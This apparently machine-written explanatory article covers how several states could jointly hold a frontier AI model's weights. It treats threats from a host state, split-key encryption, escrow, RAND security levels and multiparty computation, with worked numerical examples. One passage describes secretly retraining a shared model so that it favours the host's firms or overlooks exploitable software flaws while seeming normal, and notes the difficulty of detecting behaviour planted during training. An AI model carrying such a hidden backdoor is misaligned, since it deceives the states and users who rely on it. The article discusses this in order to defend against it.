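# Joint custody of a shared frontier AI model's weights and guarantees of equal access for member states

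## What the members would share, and how one of them could take it

Joint custody of an AI model is an arrangement in which several states train one model together and no single member can use, copy or withhold it without the consent of others. The idea comes from the debate about frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, which most states cannot afford to develop alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. The paper argues that a mid-sized economy can either buy its AI from one of the two leaders and become dependent, or go without and grow weak. A shared model would offer a third option. But the computers that run the model have to be on some state's territory,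 and that state (the host state) can do things to the model that its partners may be unable to stop or even notice.

### Weights, training and inference

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text and other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Using the trained model is called inference. The computer turns a question into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations, and converts the result into an answer, without changing the weights.

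*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, while printing costs grow with the number of readers. States therefore gain most by sharing the training, and the essay suggests that each could then run the model for its own citizens and industries. This suggestion assumes that every member gets a copy of the model, which joint custody restricts.

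Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from half a billion in 2025, though they warn that the method behind these figures has significant limitations. But copying the weights once they exist costs almost nothing. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit network link in under half an hour.

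Copying also leaves no mark on the file, because it only reads the data. Nothing in the original shows how many duplicates exist. Access records or network traffic may contain traces, but the data centre's operator keeps those records, and a host government that ordered the copying can order the operator to edit them. A state that admits to copying the weights also cannot prove that it has since deleted every duplicate.

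To use stolen weights, a state also needs the code that runs the model and a description of the model's structure. Both are small and normally sit on the same machines as the weights, so they would probably be taken too. Chips are harder to get. A modest cluster can run one copy of a frontier model, but most of the economic and military value comes from running many copies at once, which takes many more chips. A stolen model would therefore be worth far more to the United States than to a state with few chips. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in the United States in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined.

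Staff matter too, mainly for building the next model. Frontier developers protect their methods as trade secrets more than through patents, so much of the knowledge needed to build it exists only in unpublished notes and in engineers' heads. A state that takes the weights without the staff can run and adjust the model, but it will become outdated as others develop newer ones.

### Four kinds of betrayal

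The simplest way for a member to betray the others is to copy the weights in secret. It could then run the model without asking anyone, and train it further, for instance to remove restrictions that the members had agreed on. The proposed defence for stored copies is to encrypt the file and divide the key among several holders with a threshold scheme, so that an agreed number of them can recover the key together and any smaller group learns nothing about it. This does not protect a model in use, because a computer needs readable weights to calculate with them. While the model is running, two other methods can help protect it. Model splitting gives each party a different part of the model, so that it runs only when all take part, and confidential computing runs the model inside protected hardware that hides its memory from the machine's operator. Neither method prevents distillation, which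 means training a new model on the outputs of the old one. Distillation is slower than copying but takes much of the same ability, and members can only limit and record use to counter it.

The host state could also take the model openly by seizing the data centre. It could send in police or soldiers, or simply give the operator orders. It would gain both the model and the chips to run it, and the other members might lose both. They would know at once, but that would be little help if every working copy was in that building. Proposed defences include hardware that erases its secrets when someone opens it, shutdown rights for the other members, and spreading the computers over several countries. A shutdown would punish the host state, but it would also destroy something that every member paid for.

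A host can also deny its partners use of the weights without moving them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, describe how this happened to Europe. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, NATO and others access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with frontier ability to find software flaws. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. The US government lifted the order on 1 July. Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, reported that the order also covered a second model, Claude Fable 5, and that the G7 was meanwhile seeking an arrangement with AI executives for sharing frontier models.

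The Mythos episode is good evidence that a government can cut off access to a model quickly. One order to one company shut Europe out for nearly three weeks, and a joint project would be exposed to the same kind of order if its servers or its contractor came under a single member's jurisdiction. The episode is no evidence that a government would break a treaty, because the Europeans had no treaty right to Mythos and owned no part of it.

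Degraded access is harder to spot than a cut-off. The host might give one partner slower service, an older version or a smaller quota, and blame congestion. The proposed remedy is equal-access rules, with usage logs that members can check for signs of unequal treatment. For a complete cut-off, the remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the model and must release it on stated conditions. Some of the defences against theft and loss of access conflict. An escrowed copy is one more copy that could be stolen. Requiring several members' consent to run the model is strong protection against secret copying, but it lets any group large enough to block consent deny access to everyone else.

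The fourth betrayal is to alter the model in secret. A short period of further training could make it favour the host state's firms, or overlook weaknesses in software that the host's intelligence service wants to exploit, while it behaves normally on everything else. Abecassis and colleagues list manipulated model behaviour among the risks of renting computers from foreign providers, together with planted vulnerabilities and severed access. They have non-members in mind. But the risk comes from physical control of the machines, and a host state inside the partnership has that as well. (They add that better hardware security could change their assessment.)

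Members can detect some alterations by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Each member must then be able to confirm that the approved file is the one running. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware on its software and configuration, is used for this. Neither step helps if someone corrupted the model during training, before the members recorded the fingerprint. To detect that, they would need records of the training and tests that can find deliberately hidden behaviour.

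A member might cheat even though the shared model already makes it better off, partly because it may care about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with a rival rather than in absolute terms. Suppose the model adds 3 percent to one member's output and 6 percent to a rival's. Both are richer, but the first may count the outcome as a loss if it fears what the rival will do with the difference. A state that thinks this way has a motive to cheat and to suspect that others will.

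### Who would own and hold the model in three proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the earliest and most centralised of the three designs, a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work.) Signatory states would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computation, with 10^24 arithmetic operations as the suggested limit. MAGIC would work in a single facility in a neutral place, such as Singapore, on computers not connected to outside networks. Its scientists would pass background checks, work in separate compartments and risk prison for disclosure. All signatories would share equitably in the benefits.

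Hausenloy and colleagues never state who would own or hold the weights. Their design implies that the consortium would keep them in its own facilities, since they argue that states would have reason to join even without access to the internal research, and the institution would vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those from signatory countries. This is workable for the first products they expect, scientific results such as new medical treatments, because members can share a discovery without access to the model that made it. It is harder for general-purpose systems, which they expect member states to use across their economies, because a model on an isolated computer cannot answer questions from abroad. Someone would have to connect the model to an outside network or let copies leave the facility, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify which.

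The security measures proposed for MAGIC mostly guard against thieves and disloyal employees. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that took up the MAGIC idea, lists closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances, vulnerability testing and strict access policies. The original proposal's only protection against the host country's government is the choice of a neutral host.

The second proposal leaves out both superpowers. It comes from a November 2025 memo by Abecassis and colleagues, whose lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo is about what they call bridge powers, countries that have substantial talent, data and computing capacity but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. These countries would pool their resources around a few core facilities, and members are promised "guaranteed, cheap access" to the resulting models.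 Abecassis and colleagues deliberately leave open who would hold the weights. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, have a central body run them for members, release them openly, or combine these options. The drafters assume licensing only for illustration.

The custody risks depend largely on how members share the model. If a licence comes with a copy of the weights, no member can cut another off, but any member can leak the model or alter its own copy, and the partnership must rely on the licence terms to prevent this. If a central body runs the model, it is harder to copy secretly, but the state that hosts the servers can easily deny the others access. Open release removes the problems of secret copying and denied access because anyone can download the weights, but it also gives rivals outside the partnership the same model for free.

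Abecassis and colleagues also suggest that members might contribute different amounts of money, computers, data or talent, with licensing rights and access "scaled accordingly". Access would then be guaranteed but not equal. The proposal's main safeguard against withholding is political, since a blanket refusal to share is harder to sustain among members with differing strategic interests than in a single state. That is plausible for a refusal aimed at everyone, but it offers less protection to one small member whose access the others find it convenient to restrict.

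Hatz, who co-wrote the memo, restated the case with Andersson Lipcsey after the events of summer 2026. They argue that a partnership would give its members a say in how the model is trained and controlled, which no access agreement with a foreign company provides. They concede that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer methods of training across distant data centres at the scale of the largest frontier models. If those methods fall short, the partnership will have to concentrate its chips in fewer places, and the host states will matter more. *Building CERN for AI*, a related European plan from the Centre for Future Generations, likewise leaves ultimate control with the member countries.

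*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the only one of the three main proposals with a draft treaty, and the only one that plans for betrayal by its strongest member. The proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", is based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. It would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's supply of advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan is left out to make it easier for China to join later.

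The organisation itself would own the models and all other intellectual property, and members would own shares in the organisation:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing", half of it in equal parts and half by population | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

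The eight smaller founders would each hold slightly under 2 percent of the equity on average. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes and major decisions would need a broader majority. One or more existing AI companies would develop the model under contract, so their employees would handle the weights from the first day. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States.

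The international organisation therefore holds legal title to the model, but the United States hosts half the machines and, if the contractor is American, has jurisdiction over the staff. Forethought warns that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founders and giving all of them shutdown switches. The draft treaty has less detail on who may use the model. Members receive profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. They also get everything that cooperative non-members get, including paid access to models that the organisation has chosen to open up. The listed benefits do not include a right for every member to equal use of the best model.

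The author calls the text a work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", from a line of research they do not plan to continue. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports being increasingly hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. They now think it more likely that AI-driven software progress will be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In another footnote, they grant that the United States might plausibly refuse the shutdown switches.

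MAGIC and Forethought's plan both require members to stop training their own frontier models. Forethought's ban applies to training runs above 10^27 operations unless the organisation approves them. These bans make denial of access more damaging, because a state that signs and then loses access has nothing to fall back on and would need years to rebuild. The bridge-power memo contains no such ban.

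### Joint projects now under way

No joint project to train a frontier model has yet adopted joint custody. The large intergovernmental agreements of 2026 deal with other matters. In July, twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes as a body for cooperation and global governance. In November, the United States and partners including Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates backed a San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting sensitive technology and AI supply chains, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Neither report mentions a jointly trained model.

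Project Tapestry comes closest, but it takes the opposite approach to custody by giving every participant a complete copy of the model. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs it, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page describes the ownership rule as "One base model, many owners". Each participating institution or country receives the shared base model, trains it further on data that it keeps local, and sends back only the changes to the weights. It fully owns the version it builds for itself. The AI Alliance intends the shared models to be open. Most national AI projects that build models also release the weights, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

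Project Tapestry calls its aim "anti-capture". Christopher Nguyễn, its chief architect, said at the Paris planning workshop in May 2026 that nobody should take part and then find the model withdrawn because someone else's strategy has changed. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* adds that the technical design should guarantee this, since contracts and trust may fail. Giving each participant a full copy of the model does guarantee it, but only for the version already delivered. It also leaves participants free to copy, leak or modify the model. This matters little for an open model of moderate ability, but a great deal for one that can break into computer networks.

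Even here, any participant could send back a harmful change, and the next version would carry it to everybody. The workshop discussed human review of contributions, a version history, and the ability to reverse a single contributor's changes.

The project is still small. In the first trials, which finished by September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned models together by exchanging weights. Halving the number of merges between sites made the result about a third worse. The better-equipped Indian site finished its data early and took in only a couple of updates from its Australian partner, so the difference in hardware unintentionally led to unequal benefits. Tapestry's technical website describes a plan to start from an existing open model and move later to base models that the consortium owns. The working groups on governance and security have not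 yet settled what ownership would allow each participant to do. A frontier-scale run will come in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the project finds the money, chips and data.

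## Stored copies: split keys and escrow

Project Tapestry intends its model to be open, so it can give every participant the whole model. A project that keeps its model closed has to store the weights between uses. Its members will want to be sure that whoever holds the file cannot read it alone, and that they can get a working copy if their partners shut them out. Splitting the decryption key guards against theft, and escrow guards against exclusion. Strong protection against both is hard to achieve, because any arrangement that lets a wronged member reach the weights also gives a dishonest member another way to reach them.

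### How to split a key

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, typically a random number of 256 bits (32 bytes). The scrambled file is useless without the key, so the members can let almost anyone store the two-terabyte file and concentrate on guarding the key.

If five members cut the key into five pieces and took one each, no one could decrypt the model after two pieces were lost. Any four members could also recover the key without the fifth, because they would be missing only about 51 bits, few enough for a state to try every possibility.

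The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved both problems in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a curve whose formula goes up to the power t − 1. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the curve's height at zero, and each holder receives its height at a different nonzero point.

Suppose five members want any three of them to be able to recover the secret number 5. They pick two more numbers at random, 3 and 2, and form the curve f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². They do the arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so 19 becomes 2.

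| Holder | f(x) | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 + 9 + 18 = 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 + 12 + 32 = 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 + 15 + 50 = 70 | 2 |

To recover the secret, three holders each multiply their share by a number that depends only on which three are taking part, then add the results. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, which gives 3·10 − 3·2 + 15 = 39, and 39 is 5 modulo 17. For holders 3, 4 and 5, they are 10, −15 and 6, which gives 150 − 225 + 12 = −63, also 5 modulo 17.

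Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that it equals the third share plus 7, modulo 17 (3·10 − 3·2 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17). But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the two holders have. Real systems use the same arithmetic but replace 17 with a prime number larger than any 256-bit key.

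### Making, checking and renewing the shares

Whoever chooses the curve knows the secret, and mutually suspicious states would not want any member in that position. In 1991 Torben Pedersen proposed a method that avoids this. Each member privately chooses a random curve and sends every other member one point on it. Everyone then adds up the points they have received, and the totals are shares of a secret equal to the sum of all the private secrets. If the five members above had privately chosen 4, 9, 1, 16 and 9, the joint secret would be 39, or 5 modulo 17, and no member would have seen it. Rosario Gennaro and colleagues showed in 1999 that a dishonest participant could still slightly skew which key Pedersen's procedure produces, and they published a version that prevents this.

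The procedure works best with public-key encryption, where anyone can lock a file with a public key but only the matching private key opens it. The machine that stores the weights encrypts them with a fresh file key, then locks that file key with the members' joint public key. To open the file, each member applies its share of the private key to the locked file key and sends in the result. Combining enough of these results reveals the file key, and the private key never exists in one place.

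In the basic scheme, if the holders combine their shares on one computer to rebuild a master key, that computer can keep the key and open every other file locked with it without the holders' agreement. The joint public key avoids this weakness because the holders must agree separately to open each file.

A holder might also submit a false share. Suppose holder 3 reports 16 instead of 15. The group calculates 40, or 6 modulo 17, and gets a useless key. Holder 3 knows its number was one too high, so it subtracts one from the result and alone has the real secret. Paul Feldman published a remedy in 1987. Whoever chooses the curve also publishes a disguised version of its three numbers, for example 8⁵, 8³ and 8² modulo 103, which are 14, 100 and 64. Anyone can combine these to calculate what 8 raised to holder 3's share should be, which is 66. The false share gives 13, which shows that it is false.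 With numbers this small, anyone could also work back from 14 to the secret. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do so without a large quantum computer.

A thief can collect shares over several years. In 1995, Amir Herzberg and colleagues showed how holders can counter this by renewing their shares without changing the secret. The holders jointly create a second curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as 4x + x², and add its values to their old shares. The five shares become 15, 14, 2, 13 and 13. Holders 1, 2 and 3 still recover 3·15 − 3·14 + 2 = 5, but a thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 gets 9. Renewal works only if enough holders delete their old shares, and a failure to delete, like the original copying of the weights, leaves no trace.

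### Forethought's two-thirds rule

Forethought would apply a scheme of this kind to the nine founding members of its proposed project. Two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, "if technically feasible". Forethought names Shamir's scheme as one possible method in a footnote to the newsletter edition.

Opening the file takes two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it. The five founders in the Five Eyes alliance would need one more partner to open it. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could stop them only if all four refused.

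Votes, by contrast, follow equity. The United States has 52 percent and can settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Everyone else together has at most 48 percent, so no major decision can pass against the United States.

The key gives the United States no such veto. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States, and any of these could break the project's rules and decrypt weights that the United States had voted to keep closed. The group would also need a copy of the encrypted file, which it would probably have, since half of the project's computers would be outside the United States.

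The appended draft treaty creates a mismatch in the other direction. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the requirement that six founders also agree. The United States and the eight other founders together have 67 percent, barely enough, but the United States could also reach two-thirds with countries that buy in later. It might even reach two-thirds alone. Companies and individuals can buy equity but get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 percent on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. If the two-thirds is measured against only the votes that exist, the United States could then on its own order the release of the weights, and four founders could stop it only by withholding their key shares.

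A project could make the key match the votes more closely. The key could be the sum of two numbers, one held by the United States and the other split among the remaining eight founders so that any five can recover it. Opening the file would still take six founders, but one of them would have to be the United States. This would make the plan easier for Washington to accept but leave the smaller members worse off. Under either version the United States needs five partners to decrypt a stored copy, so the smaller members gain no protection against theft, and they lose the ability to recover the model if the United States leaves with its half of the computers.

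### The internet's root key

A split-key arrangement with international participants has run since 2010. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that expose forged answers. All the signatures depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Both sites store it in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it.

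Staff and outside volunteers hold a ceremony about four times a year to sign the next few months' records. Each site has seven volunteers, from several countries, who control access to the smart cards that switch on the module, and at least three of them must take part. Seven other people hold shares of a backup key, and five shares are enough to recover it. ICANN publishes the script in advance and streams the ceremony, and auditors watch it.

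The ceremonies show that a quorum of people from different countries can guard a key for years, but also that practical problems can weaken the arrangement. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and the ceremony had to wait several days for a locksmith. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some mailed the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to ICANN's staff, who signed enough records for nine months. This was sensible, and everyone could watch it on video, but that day the people at the site held all the credentials needed for signing. A host state in a joint AI project could easily claim a similar emergency.

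The case does not test protection against a host government, because ICANN and both sites are in the United States. A stolen root key would also do less damage than a stolen model. ICANN replaced the original key in 2018 and could do the same after a theft, but the members of an AI project cannot recall a stolen model.

### When the file is open

The root key never has to leave its module, because signing a few records is a small calculation, but running a frontier model takes many chips with the readable weights in their memory. Once six founders have agreed to open the file, the split key no longer protects the weights, and whoever controls those machines may be able to copy them. The split key doesn't protect the weights during training either, because they are in readable form on the training cluster before there is a finished file to encrypt.

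This weakens Forethought's clause in the case it was written for, an American takeover of the data centres once AGI exists. The American data centres would presumably be running the model by then, and the government could seize it while it was running. The key would still protect backups and files in transit, and it would help if the machines lost power during the seizure and had to reload the model.

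To extend joint control to a running model, the members would have to release the key only to hardware that can prove what software it runs, or run the model while its weights stay split among them. They could also require a quorum to approve every restart, though this would cause delays.

Ordinary security rules for staff remain necessary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two people must authorise any critical operation on a protected model. The draft is for AI companies, where both people work for the same employer. A joint project would have to require that the two come from different member states, because otherwise the host government could instruct both.

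### What to put in escrow, and how to test it

A split key does not help a member whose partners have decided to exclude it. Escrow is meant for this situation. It is common in software, where customers worry that the supplier of a program they depend on will go bankrupt. The supplier deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier can no longer maintain the program.

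The smallest useful deposit for an AI model is the weights, the code that runs them and a description of the model's structure. With these, a member that has enough chips can use the model as it stood on the day of the deposit. To keep improving the model, the member would also want the training code, the training data and the training state. The training state consists of a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. In a common set-up it takes about 12 bytes per weight, so a model with one trillion weights would need about 12 terabytes in addition to the 2 terabytes for the weights themselves. The training data may take up far more.

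An escrow deposit would still lack the know-how in engineers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends dividing a developer's methods into compartments so that as few people as possible know all of them. A full escrow deposit does the opposite by gathering the code, data and documentation in one place for someone who did not work on the model. The members could deposit the material in separately encrypted parts and release the training methods only if a member has lost access for good. This would protect the methods better but leave an excluded member with an ageing model in the meantime.

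A deposit that nobody has tested may turn out to be incomplete or corrupt. Software escrow agents offer checks of increasing thoroughness, from listing the files to building the program and comparing it with the version in use. The members of a joint project could do something similar on the day of the deposit:

1. An isolated machine loads the weights, and representatives of the members check that the cryptographic fingerprint matches that of the approved model.
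2. The machine runs a fixed set of questions, and the representatives compare the results with those of the model in service. They have to allow for small rounding differences between chips.
3. The machine encrypts the weights, and everyone records the fingerprint of the encrypted file.
4. The representatives watch the staff wipe the machine.

From then on, anyone can confirm that the encrypted file is intact without being able to read it. The members can also check that their key shares still work by jointly decrypting a dummy file encrypted with the same public key. One reason to repeat the full test rarely is that it requires decrypting the weights again.

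### Who holds the deposit and what releases it

A commercial escrow agent has to obey the courts and government of the country where it operates. The American order of June 2026 bound Anthropic, and a similar order could bind an escrow company. An international organisation with legal immunity would be harder to command, but its vault would still be on some state's territory.

Encryption makes the location less important, since neither the agent nor the local police can read the file. But someone must then release the key, and it cannot be the same six-of-nine group that controls the working copies. If four founders had cut off the fifth, they could also block its claim to the deposit, so the deposit needs a separate key that the partners do not control.

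The members could appoint five trustees in different countries and require any three of them, together with the wronged member, to open the deposit. Neither the trustees nor the member could open it without the other. However, three trustees who had been bribed or threatened could hand the whole model to one dishonest member. Changing the numbers would not remove this risk, because any group able to open the deposit for a wronged member against the wishes of the rest could also open it for a dishonest one. The choice of trustees and the rule for when they act therefore matter more than the cryptography.

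In commercial agreements, the customer asks the escrow agent for release, and the agent informs the supplier. The supplier then has a short period, often ten business days, to object, and a disputed request usually goes to arbitration. A state accused of cutting off a partner would object. If Europe had held such a right when the United States cut off access to Mythos on 12 June 2026, the objection period alone would have run until 26 June. The order ended on 1 July, probably before any arbitrator could have ruled. This kind of escrow suits a lasting exclusion but is too slow for an interruption of a few weeks, for which the members would need spare capacity that is already running.

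The fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a better model for the conditions. The agency owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan, which it finished stocking in December 2019. A state can buy from the reserve if political or other exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply for power reactors and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. The state must also have an inspection agreement in force with the agency, and the inspectors must have no unresolved concerns about it. The agency's director general decides whether the state meets these conditions, and the state must pay in advance.

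The donors and suppliers settled the conditions beforehand and do not vote on each request. Setting conditions in advance would greatly improve on Forethought's draft treaty, which has no escrow clause and makes enforcement a major decision. A finding that the United States had broken the treaty would therefore need two-thirds of the votes, and thus the consent of the United States. An automatic trigger, such as thirty consecutive days without service confirmed by an independent technical body, would be worth more to the smaller founders than a share of the votes.

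The bank has limits as a precedent. No state is known to have drawn on it, so its rules are untested in a real dispute. Uranium is also much easier to lend safely than a model. Inspectors can weigh it, a reactor uses it up, and a recipient has no means of making more. A member that receives a model's weights keeps them permanently, even if the dispute that justified the release ends a week later. The bank also had to arrange transit through Russia and China in advance because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The AI equivalent is to reserve chips in advance, since a member without enough of them could not use the weights.

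### How fast a deposit ages

Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model deposited today will soon lag behind the best ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave about 15 points a year. For scale, GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, scores 150, and its successor GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167.

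If the project keeps up with the frontier and deposits its latest model at regular intervals, the gap just before each new deposit would be roughly as follows:

| Time between deposits | Gap to the frontier |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 to 3.8 points |
| 6 months | 7 to 7.5 points |
| 12 months | 14 to 15 points |

Each month spent arguing about a release adds more than one point to the gap. After the release, the gap keeps growing unless the member can train the model further, and improved methods elsewhere make it grow faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A member that receives weights without methods would miss out on these savings. Escrow therefore cannot keep a country at the frontier, though it can keep hospitals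 and ministries running on a familiar model for a year or two.

Frequent deposits keep the gap small but require handling the weights more often. The members might deposit only the previous version of the model, which would make the vault a less tempting target. This reduces the danger less than the index implies, because the index only compares a model with the current frontier, and a model that could break into hospital networks last year can still break into unpatched ones.

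### More copies, more ways in

The standard security advice is to keep few copies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From the third level up, the weights must stay in a small number of centrally managed locations, several people including a senior executive must approve each new full copy, and no outside service may have access. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies. RAND warns that protecting one copy very well does little good if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

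The fifth level goes further and forbids any alternative way to recover a lost key, which means that losing the key makes the file permanently unreadable. Escrow exists to provide an alternative way in, so an ordinary escrow agreement would conflict with RAND's advice on both outside access and recovery.

Careful design can remove part of the conflict. A key split into nine shares, any six of which can unlock the weights, survives the loss of three without a back door, because the spare shares are part of the main key scheme. An escrow agent that stores only an encrypted file does not have the kind of access to the weights that worries RAND. RAND also accepts several protected sites, each with its own copy, provided that all of them meet the standard. Its 2026 work on algorithmic insights builds on its existing security levels without changing them. Thiergart and colleagues start from RAND's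 top level and also allow more than one enclosure containing weights, each within a single building, with large transfers between them on encrypted drives.

Every site where somebody can decrypt the weights has to be defended, and each one adds to the risk of theft. Suppose that each site has a 2 percent chance of a successful theft in a given year, independently of the others. The risk is then 2 percent with one site and nearly 8 percent with four. If each site also has an independent 2 percent chance of being destroyed, losing all four is almost impossible. A project that fears theft more than loss should therefore store several encrypted copies but allow decryption at only one or two sites. Defending even those will be expensive. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024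 that nobody could yet achieve its fifth security level, and Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029.

### What a departing member takes along

A member may also choose to leave. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, so the general law of treaties would apply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out the relevant rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state can leave a treaty without an exit clause if all the parties consent, or if they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances is grounds for leaving only under narrow conditions. A founder that had stopped training its own models might therefore remain legally bound to a project that no longer served it.

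Finke discusses treaties that limit AI training, and recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared earlier. Finke chose it because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and signatories should have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. The same period would be too short for a member leaving a joint project, because it might cover only the construction of a data centre, and the member would also need to find chips, hire staff and train its own model.

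It is harder to decide what a departing member should receive. If every departing member gets a copy of the latest weights, a state could join, wait for a breakthrough and then leave with it. If departing members get nothing, they must rely on their partners' goodwill, and cautious states may never join. When the United Kingdom left the European Union, for example, it lost its place in the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and the government gave up on recovering the roughly £1.2 billion it had contributed.

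As a compromise, the remaining members could guarantee the departing member paid use of the model through the notice period and for perhaps two years afterwards, and buy back its equity. The departing member would receive the weights only if the others broke that guarantee, through the same trustees and triggers as in any other escrow claim. This would give it time to build a replacement without rewarding it for leaving. But it would have to rely on its former partners for those two years, which may be too much to ask if it left because of a quarrel with them.

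The remaining members must also renew their key shares and leave the former member out. With eight founders left, two-thirds rounds up to six, so three members can block decryption, where it previously took four. Even after the renewal, the former member's old share and five other old shares could open any old copy of the encrypted file. At least four of the nine original holders must therefore destroy their old shares, and the others cannot check that they did.

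## Running a model that no member holds whole

Members can keep joint control while the model runs by ensuring that no single computer ever holds all the weights in readable form. Two cryptographic methods, secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption, can do this, but both make language models extremely slow. Model splitting, which gives each member a different part of the model, is much faster, but nobody can prove how much protection it gives.

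### Multiparty computation

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate with numbers that none of them knows. They hold each number as a set of random-looking shares that add up to it. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its shares of both. Multiplication is harder, and the usual method is one that Donald Beaver published in 1991.

Suppose France and Japan want to multiply a hidden weight, 5, by a hidden input, 3, working modulo 17 as before. A dealer has given them shares of two random numbers, 4 and 7, and of their product, 28, which is 11 modulo 17.

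| Number | France's share | Japan's share | Sum (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Input x | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Random number a | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Random number b | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Product c = ab | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Each country subtracts its share of a from its share of w and announces the result. The two results add up to w − a, which is 1. They do the same with x and b and get 13. Neither country can learn anything about the 5 or the 3 from these sums, because a and b are random and used only once. Each country then takes its share of c and adds 1 times its share of b and 13 times its share of a. France alone also adds 1 × 13. France ends up with 14 and Japan with 1, which add up to 15, the product of 5 and 3.

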